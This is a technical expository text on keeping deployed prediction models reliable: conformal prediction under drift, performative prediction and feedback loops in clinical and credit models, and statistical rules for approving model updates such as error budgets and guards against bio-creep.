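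A checker that blocks dangerous actions can also interfere with learning. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers to balance a simulated pole by replacing each dangerous action with a fallback's action and training the learner on the replacement. They trained others on their own dangerous actions, which were never carried out, with a large penalty attached. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the controllers trained on replacements proposed a dangerous action every time, while those trained with penalties never did. An office whose staff correct a model's proposals should therefore keep both the rejected proposals and the corrections as training data.

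### Limits on the error rate

*Conformal prediction* is one way to control how often a prediction is wrong, which a permitted set does not do. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, such as a range for a household's income or a list of possible diagnoses. A *miss* occurs when the true answer is outside the set. The operator chooses a target miss rate α, and the method uses past errors to decide how large the sets must be. The standard guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases makes no difference. Drift violates this requirement.

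Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the requirement by adjusting the sets after each result. The system uses a working miss rate αₜ in place of the target and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ gives larger sets. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct predictions cancel one miss.

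If the working rate falls below 0, the system includes every possible answer and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and the system must miss. The working rate therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1, and since it also keeps a running total of excess misses, that total cannot grow without limit. After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (T · γ).

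This holds for any sequence of data, even one that the system's own decisions have altered. For a starting rate of 0.1 and the same step size, the bound is 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions, which is a weak guarantee, and 1.8 points after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound to 19/T, but the sets then swing more between very large and very small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how much share prices would vary from day to day. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ranges from a non-adaptive method often missed the true value during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near its target. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the non-adaptive method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

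*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the whole sequence. A system could repeat a cycle of nine sets containing every possible answer and one empty set, which would miss exactly 10% of the time and be useless. Like other overall figures, the average can also hide differences between groups. A miss rate of 10% could be 5% for 8,000 patients and 30% for another 2,000.

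The guarantee is also easy to break by accident. Engineers often keep a control setting within its range by resetting it whenever it crosses a limit. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, explain that this deletes part of the running total. In the example above, nine correct predictions should follow a miss at the lower limit, but the reset removes that requirement. Their method lets the setting move past its limits and changes the action instead. A ride-hailing platform that needs to find an available driver would ask every driver when the setting is beyond one limit, and none when it is beyond the other. The platform only needs to learn whether one of the drivers it asked took the job. But the method requires that the system always be able to choose every option, and a benefits office with staff for 500 reviews cannot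 review 10,000 claims.

An operator may need a limit that holds at all times, not just on average. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of an inspection team that can make one more correction for every ten parts it inspects. After t parts, the number of misses cannot exceed αt, rounded down. With α = 0.1, no misses are allowed among the first nine parts, so the system must list every possible fault for each of them.

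To stay within such a limit, even a system that knows the true probabilities must give larger sets than it would otherwise need. Suppose each prediction has exactly a 10% chance of a miss. After 1,000 predictions, the expected number of misses is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the system will be over its 10% quota in nearly half of all runs. The quota also applies after every earlier prediction. A single miss among the first nine would break it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. Liu shows that the chance of never breaking the quota shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions grows, so the system needs the larger sets to keep some of its quota in reserve.

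Liu calculates the smallest possible total of this extra set size over T predictions. The answer depends on when the operator measures it.

| When the operator measures the cost | Growth | At T = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| At a final round known in advance | log T | 14 |
| At the round where the expected cost is highest | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| At the worst round of each run, identified afterwards | √T | 1,000 |

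These rates hold only if the cases are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, the largest possible set is finite, and set size and miss rate are smoothly related. Under all three measures, the penalty per prediction shrinks towards zero.

Liu also tested the adaptive method on California house prices with a simple guard, which gives the full range of possible prices whenever another miss would break the quota. The unguarded method exceeded its quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. The guard prevented all violations and lengthened the average range by 2.9% for one prediction model and 4.1% for the other. It still works under drift if each true answer arrives before the next prediction, but Liu's results on how short the ranges can be do not extend to drifting data.

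### Benefits, medicine and credit

Prompt feedback is the assumption that fails most often. Results can arrive late, and claims that nobody reviews never get one. Liu shows that a fixed delay leaves the three growth rates unchanged, but the delay can still make a hard limit impractical. If the benefits office has 1,500 predictions waiting for a review result, it must count each one as a possible miss unless the prediction included every possible answer. To stay within a 10% quota with 1,500 possible misses, it would need to have made at least 15,000 predictions.

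Credit decisions have the same gap in feedback. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that decides for each patient whether to test for a disease or predict the result, and sees the true answer only if it tests. With high probability, the paper's method keeps the share of wrong answers below a chosen limit at every point. For T patients, it needs only about √T more tests than a hospital that knew the risk formula from the start. That is about 100 extra tests for 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and logarithms. The result assumes that patients come from an unchanging population, that a logistic formula describes their risk correctly, and that the test is accurate and immediate. It therefore doesn't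 cover outcomes that no test can reveal at once, such as whether a transplant patient will survive the year.

The second assumption, a known baseline, is reasonable for a method long used under stable conditions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) assumes that the baseline is known when it is a company's existing strategy. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) points out that new applications often lack the data and experience for a reliable estimate. Wu and colleagues show that a learner can estimate the baseline as it goes with little loss in performance, but their proof requires the baseline to stay the same.

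Drift can make an old estimate of the baseline either too strict or too lax. If the managers of the office with rules A and B use rule A as the baseline, with the old success rate of 20%, then at α = 0.1 the learner must find errors in at least 18% of reviews. After the reform, A finds errors in 8% and B in 10%, so using either one reduces the surplus. Once none is left, Conservative UCB returns to A and stays there, although B is now better. By contrast, mortality in British and Irish heart surgery fell between 2001 and 2011, so a learner held to the 2001 figure could have done considerably worse than the surgeons of 2011 without breaking its limit.

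The third assumption is that losses are bounded. Wu and colleagues put expected rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst option earns nothing, but a loan can lose a large sum. Suppose a bank earns an average of €100 on each loan under its existing policy and must keep 90% of that profit. Each ordinary loan then adds €10 to its surplus. A trial loan of €10,000 that the borrower never repays uses up €10,090, so the bank needs 1,009 ordinary loans to cover it, compared with nine in the earlier example.

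Every outcome in medicine and benefits can be given a number between 0 and 1, but the choice of numbers determines what the guarantee means. If a death counts as 0 and an ordinary recovery as 1, a constraint on the total allows enough recoveries to offset a death. If a wrongly stopped benefit counts as one error, the total is the same whether the household waits a week for its money or loses its home.

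## Theory and simulation of retraining on outcomes the system has influenced

Most of the guarantees above assume that a learner's choices determine which outcomes it sees but don't change the outcomes themselves. In credit and medicine, predictions often do change them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A medical warning usually makes the predicted harm less likely, because doctors act on it.

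### A score that predicts its own effect

Suppose 40% of a certain group of patients will have an emergency hospital admission within a year if nobody intervenes. Doctors who see a predicted risk p give extra care in proportion to it, and the admission rate falls to

0.4 − 0.5p.

A model trained before anyone uses a score predicts 0.4. Doctors act on that score, and the next year's rate is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. When the health service retrains the model on that year's records, the score drops to 0.2, so doctors give less extra care and the rate rises to 0.3. Further retraining gives scores of 0.3, 0.25, 0.275 and so on, with each change half the size of the last. The score p settles at about 0.267, where p = 0.4 − 0.5p.

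The settled score of 26.7% is accurate as long as doctors keep acting on it, because 26.7% of the patients then have an emergency admission. But their risk without extra care is still 40%. If a manager mistook the score for the risk without extra care and ended that care for everyone scoring below 30%, the group's admissions would rise by half.

Retraining also left patients worse off. With the first score, 200 of every 1,000 patients had an emergency admission, compared with 267 under the score that retraining settled on. The first score predicted twice as many admissions as were recorded that year, but it prompted more care. A health service might reasonably decide that the extra care costs too much, but retraining for accuracy reduces care without anyone making that decision.

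Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this process *naive updating* and compare it to flu vaccination. Once most people are vaccinated, flu looks like a small risk, and a model trained on the new records could make vaccination seem unnecessary. An operator can easily make this mistake by attributing the model's errors to drift from outside causes when the model's own use produced them.

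Under naive updating, the score may never settle. If doctors respond more strongly, so that the rate is 0.4 − p, the score alternates between 0.4 and 0, and patients get no extra care every second year. Liley and colleagues prove that the score generally ends up alternating between two values if, at the point where it could settle, a small rise in the score lowers the observed rate by at least as much. Their proof assumes new patients in each round and otherwise constant conditions.

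### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues extend the analysis to models with many parameters, written θ. Once a model is in use, its parameters give rise to a distribution of features and outcomes, D(θ). At each retraining, the operator picks the parameters with the lowest average loss, or prediction error, on the data that arose under the previous ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the parameters approach a single stable point if

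ε < γ/β.

- **ε (sensitivity)** is the most that the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the parameters.
- **β (smoothness)** is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in a data point or in the parameters.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the least curvature of the loss, a measure of how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

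Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the admissions example, the only parameter is the score. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2. Raising the score by 0.1 moves the admission rate by 0.05, so ε is 0.5 and the distance halves each time, as it did above. With the stronger response, ε is 1, the condition fails, and the score keeps swinging.

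*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the three assumptions fails, although it still may. A neural network's loss is usually not strongly convex in the network's parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

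Keeping old data can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining settles in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one. In the example with the stronger response, the admission rate is 0.4 before anyone uses the score and 0 in the first year of use. A model trained equally on both periods predicts 0.2. The next year's rate is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the score stays at 0.2, which is still only half the risk without extra care.

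Online learning can have a similar damping effect if each update moves the score only part of the way towards the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such small steps also lead to a stable point, though their proof assumes a stricter limit on how strongly the model affects the data than the proof for full retraining does.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arise under a stable model give no reason to change it. Another model might have a lower loss on the data that would arise if it were deployed. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest such loss optimal.

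For example, a video site might show a video more prominently when its model predicts that a visitor will watch it. Suppose a predicted chance p leads to an actual chance of 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable prediction is 0.75, because the actual chance is then also 0.75. A prediction of 0.833 is too high, since it leads to an actual chance of only 0.767. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because people are easier to predict when they are closer to certain to watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing people's behavior *steering*, as opposed to learning.

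Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. But both definitions are based on prediction error, not on how many patients end up in hospital. The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, so it leaves out drift from outside causes.

### Simulated use in intensive care

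Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated these effects with records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury after admission to intensive care. No real doctor saw the predictions, so the researchers set how often simulated doctors would act on a prediction and how often acting would help the patient.

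ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the losses from the final version, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023.

| Scenario | What the researchers did | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trained a mortality model on one period, applied it to the next, changed some predicted deaths to survivals, and retrained | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining |
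| A later model | Let a kidney-injury model prevent some of the deaths linked to kidney injury, then trained a new mortality model on the altered records | 8–15% of specificity |
| Two models at once | Let doctors act on one model's prediction, which made the other's out of date | 1–28% of each model's effective accuracy |

*Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag. The losses are relative, so a 39% loss in the 2022 preprint is a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, which raises the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730.

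These figures depend heavily on how doctors are assumed to respond to alarms. In the first two scenarios, Vaid and colleagues varied the share of correct alarms that led doctors to act and prevent the outcome from 5% to 75%. In the preprint, the later mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when that share was 5%, and to 0.54 when it was 50%.

They also assumed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged, and that the outcome would then occur. This matters when doctors prevent few deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them. With a specificity of 0.44, it leaves 396 of the other 900 patients unflagged. If doctors save 5% of the 90, they prevent between four and five deaths. Neglecting 1% of the 396 adds about four deaths among patients who looked low-risk.

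Vaid and colleagues reset the alarm threshold after each retraining so that the model caught 90% of deaths. To catch deaths among apparently low-risk patients, the model has to flag many more survivors, so the assumed neglect of low-risk patients may explain part of the loss in specificity. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, and only a little further, to 0.41, when they prevented 50%. Vaid and colleagues report, however, that retraining also impaired models in simulations without neglect.

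Part of the loss in Vaid and colleagues' study may also come from how they measured it. They tested their retrained models on records that included patients whom doctors had saved after a correct warning, and these patients look like false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors treating more of the patients flagged by an existing model. The measured AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and effective, although the model's true performance had not changed.

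In the third scenario, a prediction counts towards effective accuracy only if it is correct and still valid. Once doctors act on one model's prediction, the simulation treats the other model's prediction as invalid, even if it would have proved right. The 28% loss occurred when doctors acted on 75% of correct alarms, but there was almost no loss when they acted on 10%. The simulation is therefore better evidence that these losses can occur than of how large they would be in a particular hospital.

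### Outcomes seen only for selected cases

Before retraining a model, an operator must decide how to treat cases with no recorded outcome, such as refused loans and unreviewed claims. Treating the missing outcomes as good produces a false record. In the benefits office's January figures, 4% of the 9,500 claims from steady-wage households, or about 380, contain an error. If the office reviews only the 500 irregular-hours claims and records all others as correct, its training data will contain none of those errors, and a model trained on that data would predict that steady-wage households never make errors.

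A model trained only on cases with known outcomes can still misjudge risk if those cases are unusual. Suppose 1,000 seasonal workers apply for loans and 12% of them would default. Loan officers approve only 50, all with large savings, and 4% of those default. A model trained on the approved loans, without savings as an input, will estimate a 4% risk for every seasonal worker. A lender that relied on this estimate to approve all 1,000 would expect 40 defaults and get 120.

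In medicine, the missing information is often what would have happened under a different treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients for whom a model predicts at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save them, but the hospital would not find out because none of them receive it.

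### Accurate predictions that do harm

Operators often check a deployed model by testing whether it still ranks cases well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can pass this check. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit.

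Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 would survive six months if all received radiotherapy and 20 if none did.

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
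| Only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUROC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. To someone monitoring only the AUROC, the model would appear to have improved.

A useful model can look worse for the opposite reason. If doctors start giving high-risk patients an effective treatment that nobody received before, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUROC falls. To interpret a change in AUROC, an operator needs to know who received treatment before and after the model was introduced. The paper's exact results cover a simple case, with one yes/no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or nobody.

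van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes. In the admissions example, the score of 0.4 was correct before doctors used it and too high afterwards because their extra care worked. A rule that required calibration to stay the same would have rejected it.

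### Models trained on their own labels

Sometimes a model's output goes into the records as if it were the true outcome. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study models that learn from such records. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels another k, and the operator retrains on the growing dataset. If the bias in a model's labels never differs from the bias in its training data by more than δ, then the total amplification of the original bias is at most

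(m + k)/m × δ,

however many rounds follow. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a tenth, it is 10δ. If they label none, the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses labels. Taori and Hashimoto describe a set of pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with no visible difference between them. A model that always chooses the likelier label will call them all nurses, so the share of nurses rises from 67% in the pictures to 100% in its labels. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the original proportion, but it labels only about 56% of the pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the first model.

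In experiments, language models retrained partly on their own text became more toxic and repetitive. This happened less when the models sampled words at random according to their probabilities than when they used beam search, which searches for the most probable text.

A benefits office can create the same loop if staff accept the software's findings without checking. Suppose they do this in 400 of 500 monthly reviews and investigate the other 100 independently. The multiplier is then 5, so if each version can overstate the error rate in its training data by up to 2 percentage points, the overstatement could grow to as much as 10 points. The theorem assumes that both groups of cases come from the same population, so the office should choose the 100 at random.

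### Remedies

These problems need different remedies because different information is missing.

| Problem | What the training data lack | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment lowers the observed risk | The risk without treatment | Leave some random cases to ordinary practice, or adjust for treatment |
| The operator refuses or does not review some cases | Any outcome for those cases | Approve or review some of them at random |
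| Low-scoring patients lose treatment | Their outcomes with treatment | Test the treatment on some of them in a trial |
| The model supplies its own labels | Independent outcomes | Mark the model's labels and have people check a random sample |

Most of these remedies depend on recording which predictions people acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend keeping such records and simulated two ways to use them. One adds a feature that marks patients for whom doctors acted on a prediction, and the other removes those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Removing the patients also leaves fewer examples of the outcome, because doctors act mainly on high-risk cases.

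Liley and colleagues suggest a *hold-out set*, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. If the operator chooses them at random, their outcomes give an unbiased estimate of the risk under ordinary practice. But these patients lose any benefit the score brings. In the admissions example, holding out 500 patients in the first year would lead to 100 more emergency admissions, since their rate would be 40% instead of 20%, and the risk estimate would have a typical chance error of about 2 percentage points. Holding out 100 patients would lead to only 20 more admissions, but the error would be about 5 points.

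The objection is weaker while nobody knows whether the score helps, because the hold-out patients get the care that everyone had before, like the control group in a clinical trial. Once there is good evidence that the score helps, withholding it is much harder to justify.

The 50 random reviews in the benefits office raise a different ethical problem, because they burden some households with an extra check but do not withhold a benefit. Over a year, about 570 of these reviews would cover steady-wage households and find about 23 errors. That is enough to show that the error rate among these households is not zero.

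*Causal adjustment* is meant to estimate the missing outcomes without a hold-out set. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Suppose 500 patients have a 50% risk without treatment and another 500 have a 10% risk. Doctors treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Among the 500 untreated patients, 90 have the outcome, or 18%, which is too low because most untreated patients come from the low-risk group. Counting each untreated high-risk patient five times and each untreated low-risk patient 1.25 times restores the original mix and gives the correct figure, 30%.

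This works only if the records include whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others. If doctors tended to treat patients who looked frail but did not record the frailty, the untreated patients would be healthier than their records suggest and the estimate would be too low. The method also fails if doctors treat everyone in a group, because that leaves no untreated patients to count. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer to train such models on randomised trials, though trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the time they finish.

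Scotland had to deal with these effects when developing a replacement for a score that doctors were already using. SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Re-admission and Admission) predicts a person's risk of emergency admission over the next 12 months. Version 3, which came into use in 2012–13, gives monthly scores for almost the entire population that family doctors can see. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, a model trained on records of 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3's scores.

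If version 3 gave high scores to people with a certain risk factor, and doctors responded with closer follow-up, that factor would look less dangerous in version 4's training data. Replacing version 3 with version 4 could then lower those patients' scores and end the follow-up that was keeping them out of hospital. In principle, doctors could act on version 3 first and then use version 4 to see how much risk remained. The researchers considered this impractical and proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores. If a patient scored 40% on version 3 and 20% on version 4, doctors would see a score of 40%.

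Version 4 alone had a slightly higher AUROC than version 3 (0.799 compared with 0.781), and using the higher of each patient's two risk scores gave slightly worse discrimination and calibration than version 4 alone. The proposal guards against underestimating risk, but it can also preserve old errors. If a new treatment has made a condition less dangerous, version 4's lower score may be correct, but the patient will still appear as high-risk. The researchers also could not measure how much version 3 had changed admissions, because it was so widely available that they could not observe the health service without it.

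## Simulations of rules for approving updates

An *update gate* is a test that a proposed new version must pass before it replaces the current one. Because a gate relies on a sample of cases, it can approve a version that is worse or reject one that is better. More data makes both mistakes rarer, but a manufacturer can propose new versions for years, and each proposal is another chance for a mistake. In a simulation, researchers set the true quality of each version, so they can count how often a gate makes either mistake.

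### Acceptable updates

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied rules that approve updates automatically. They assumed the manufacturer could propose any update, including a harmful one, because a company can profit from releasing a new product that is no better than the old one.

They call a new version *acceptable* relative to an old one if no performance measure falls by more than a set amount and at least one improves. For measures m₁, m₂ and so on, this means

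mₖ(new) ≥ mₖ(old) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(new) > mₖ(old) for at least one k.

Here εₖ is the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss on measure k that still counts as acceptable.

One example is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It had a specificity of 89% and a *sensitivity* of 87%, meaning that it flagged 87% of patients with a blockage. With a margin of five percentage points on both measures, an update with 84% sensitivity and 92% specificity would be acceptable. One with 81% sensitivity and 95% specificity would not, because sensitivity falls by six points. Nor would one with 86% sensitivity and 88% specificity, because neither measure improves.

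Under the gate, an update is unacceptable until the data show otherwise, so a narrower margin requires more data. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of patients with a blockage. An 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss in sensitivity, at the usual 5% error level, requires about 250 patients with a blockage. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 1,000. If only one scanned patient in 20 has a blockage, finding 1,000 takes about 20,000 scans.

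### Bio-creep

*Bio-creep* is a gradual decline in performance over a series of updates, each of which passed its own test. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug can be approved for being almost as good as the last one, which was almost as good as the one before.

Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85, and the margin is 0.05 for both. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates with each update.

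| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8500 | 0.8500 |
| After 1 update | 0.8250 | 0.8625 |
| After 2 updates | 0.8375 | 0.8375 |
| After 3 updates | 0.8125 | 0.8500 |
| After 4 updates | 0.8250 | 0.8250 |
| After 16 updates | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, because one measure falls by only half the allowed margin and the other improves. But every two updates lower both measures by a net 0.0125. After 16 updates, the model misses 250 of every 1,000 patients with the condition instead of 150, and it raises 100 more false alarms per 1,000 patients without it.

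The problem in this series is which version each proposal is compared with. Larger samples would not help, because no test gives a wrong answer. A gate that compares each proposal with every version approved so far rejects the second update, because that update scores below the original on both measures.

A manufacturer could produce such a series without meaning to. Feng and colleagues mention developers who simplify a model, switch to cheaper inputs or repeatedly fit it too closely to their training data.

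### Six policies and an error budget

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for a model that gives yes/no answers, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity.

| Policy | When it approves a new version |
|---|---|
| Approve all | Always |
| Compare with last | If the version passes a test at the 5% level against the most recently approved one |
| Compare with first | If it passes a test at the 5% level against the original |
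| Limit bad approvals | If it passes against every version approved so far, at a level set by an error budget |
| Limit the bad-approval ratio | As above, but the budget grows when the model improves |
| Never update | Never |

A 5% significance level limits the chance of error in one test, not across a long series of tests. If a manufacturer proposes 20 versions that each fall just short of acceptable, a gate that tests each at the 5% level will approve one of them on average. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

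Two of the policies use a budget to limit errors over the whole series of updates. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier, so bio-creep counts as an error. They compare the new version with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. The gate can therefore approve a bad version only if that version passes the first comparison it should fail. If the chance of that is at most 1%, the chance of approving the version is also at most 1%, whether there are two comparisons or twenty. The gate uses only data collected after the manufacturer proposed the version, so a model cannot pass by memorising the test cases.

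The *error budget* is the expected number of bad approvals the policy allows within a moving window. In the simulations, it was 0.2 for a window of 15 periods. Each proposal uses an amount of the budget equal to the level at which the gate tests it, and the gate recovers that amount when the proposal's tests leave the window.

Suppose a manufacturer proposes one version a month. If the gate spreads the budget evenly, it tests each proposal at a level of about 0.2/15, or 1.3%. If it instead tests each of the first four proposals at a level of 0.05, it uses up the budget and cannot approve a later proposal until the first one leaves the window, more than a year after the manufacturer submitted it.

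With an infinite window, the gate never regains the error allowance it uses and eventually has almost none left for new proposals. With a finite window, errors can add up, since a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 periods allows two in 150 periods. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic gate.

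The ratio policy rewards improvement by dividing the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new *benchmarks*, which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark with no margin for loss. Two new benchmarks in a window can raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.6. Ordinary approvals do not raise the budget, because a manufacturer could accumulate them without any improvement. For example, it could alternate between a version with 86% sensitivity and 84% specificity and one with 84% sensitivity and 86% specificity, since each is acceptable relative to the other.

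### Results by scenario

The table gives specificity averaged over all the periods in each scenario. Sensitivity ranks the policies in almost the same order.

| Policy | Gradual decline | Alternating quality | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | Not reported | 0.762 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Compare with last | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Compare with first | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
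| Limit bad approvals | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| Limit the bad-approval ratio | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.757 |
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |

In the gradual-decline scenario, the manufacturer proposed updates like those in the bio-creep example for 200 periods. Under the policy that compared each update with the last version, specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. Under both budgeted policies, specificity and sensitivity ended within about 0.01 of their starting values. Feng and colleagues omitted the policy of approving everything here because it eventually left a model no better than guessing.

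The scenario with alternating quality is more realistic. Proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The policy of comparing each proposal with the first version did badly because that version had a poor specificity, about 0.70. Once the model had reached 0.80, a proposal at 0.75 was worse than the current model but still easily beat the original. This policy approved about 42 updates on average and made more than six bad approvals in its worst window.

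Comparing each proposal with the last version worked best in this scenario. This policy rarely approved a bad update, and it could test every proposal at the 5% level, while the budgeted policies had to use stricter levels. Their extra protection had no benefit here and lowered average specificity by 0.004. Bio-creep requires a series of small losses that each pass the test, which this manufacturer's proposals did not produce.

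The manufacturer started with a model trained on only 20 cases and kept refitting the same kind of model with more data, so almost every update helped. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a specificity between 0.954 and 0.958, but the strict ones took longer to get there. A strict policy can catch up because small improvements add up until they are easy to detect.

In the scenario with large improvements, each proposal was four percentage points better on both measures than the version in use, so an approval rule that failed to approve one could not make up for it with a larger improvement later. Average specificity was up to 0.037 lower under the budgeted policies than under a policy of approving every proposal.

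No policy did best in every scenario, and an operator does not know in advance what kind of updates a manufacturer will propose. The budgeted policies never did best, and in the scenario with more training data their average specificity was 0.070 lower than when every update was approved. But unlike the other policies that allowed updates, they made no bad approvals when quality declined or alternated. They are therefore a reasonable choice where a decline would be dangerous, but less suitable where most updates are good and patients need them soon.

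### When the population changes

These guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. A test on the past five months of data compares two versions over those months, and the approval rule relies on the result still holding after approval.

Feng and colleagues also simulated performance that changed over time. When performance rose and fell but the proposed version was always worse than the current one, the budgeted policy still made few errors. In another simulation, each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The gate approved some proposals during their good periods, and average specificity fell to 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing a version only in winter and then using it all year.

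Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on the budgets. But manufacturers often update a model because conditions have changed, and such changes can alter the ranking.

A follow-up by Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, takes a different approach. The system can abstain from making a prediction, for example by referring the patient to a doctor or ordering another test. Each abstention has a fixed cost δ, on the same scale as the loss from a wrong prediction. The method, called learning to approve, does not commit to one gate. It runs several at once, from one that approves everything to one that always abstains, and gives each a weight. After every period, it multiplies each weight by

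exp(−λ × loss in that period)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate λ determines how fast the weights respond.

Suppose λ is 1.6, and the loss per period is 0.1 for a gate that always abstains and 0.3 for an overconfident gate. If both gates start with equal weight, after ten periods the overconfident gate has exp(−1.6 × 0.2 × 10), or about 4%, of the abstaining gate's weight. The method can therefore include risky gates, because their weight shrinks if they perform badly.

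Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin, as long as the population changes by no more than a known amount between periods. The changes may depend on which versions the gate approved, so the proof covers some of the feedback loops not accounted for in the earlier policies. But the margin can be wide: in the simulations it was 60% of δ, which would allow the system to do considerably worse on average than if it never made a prediction.

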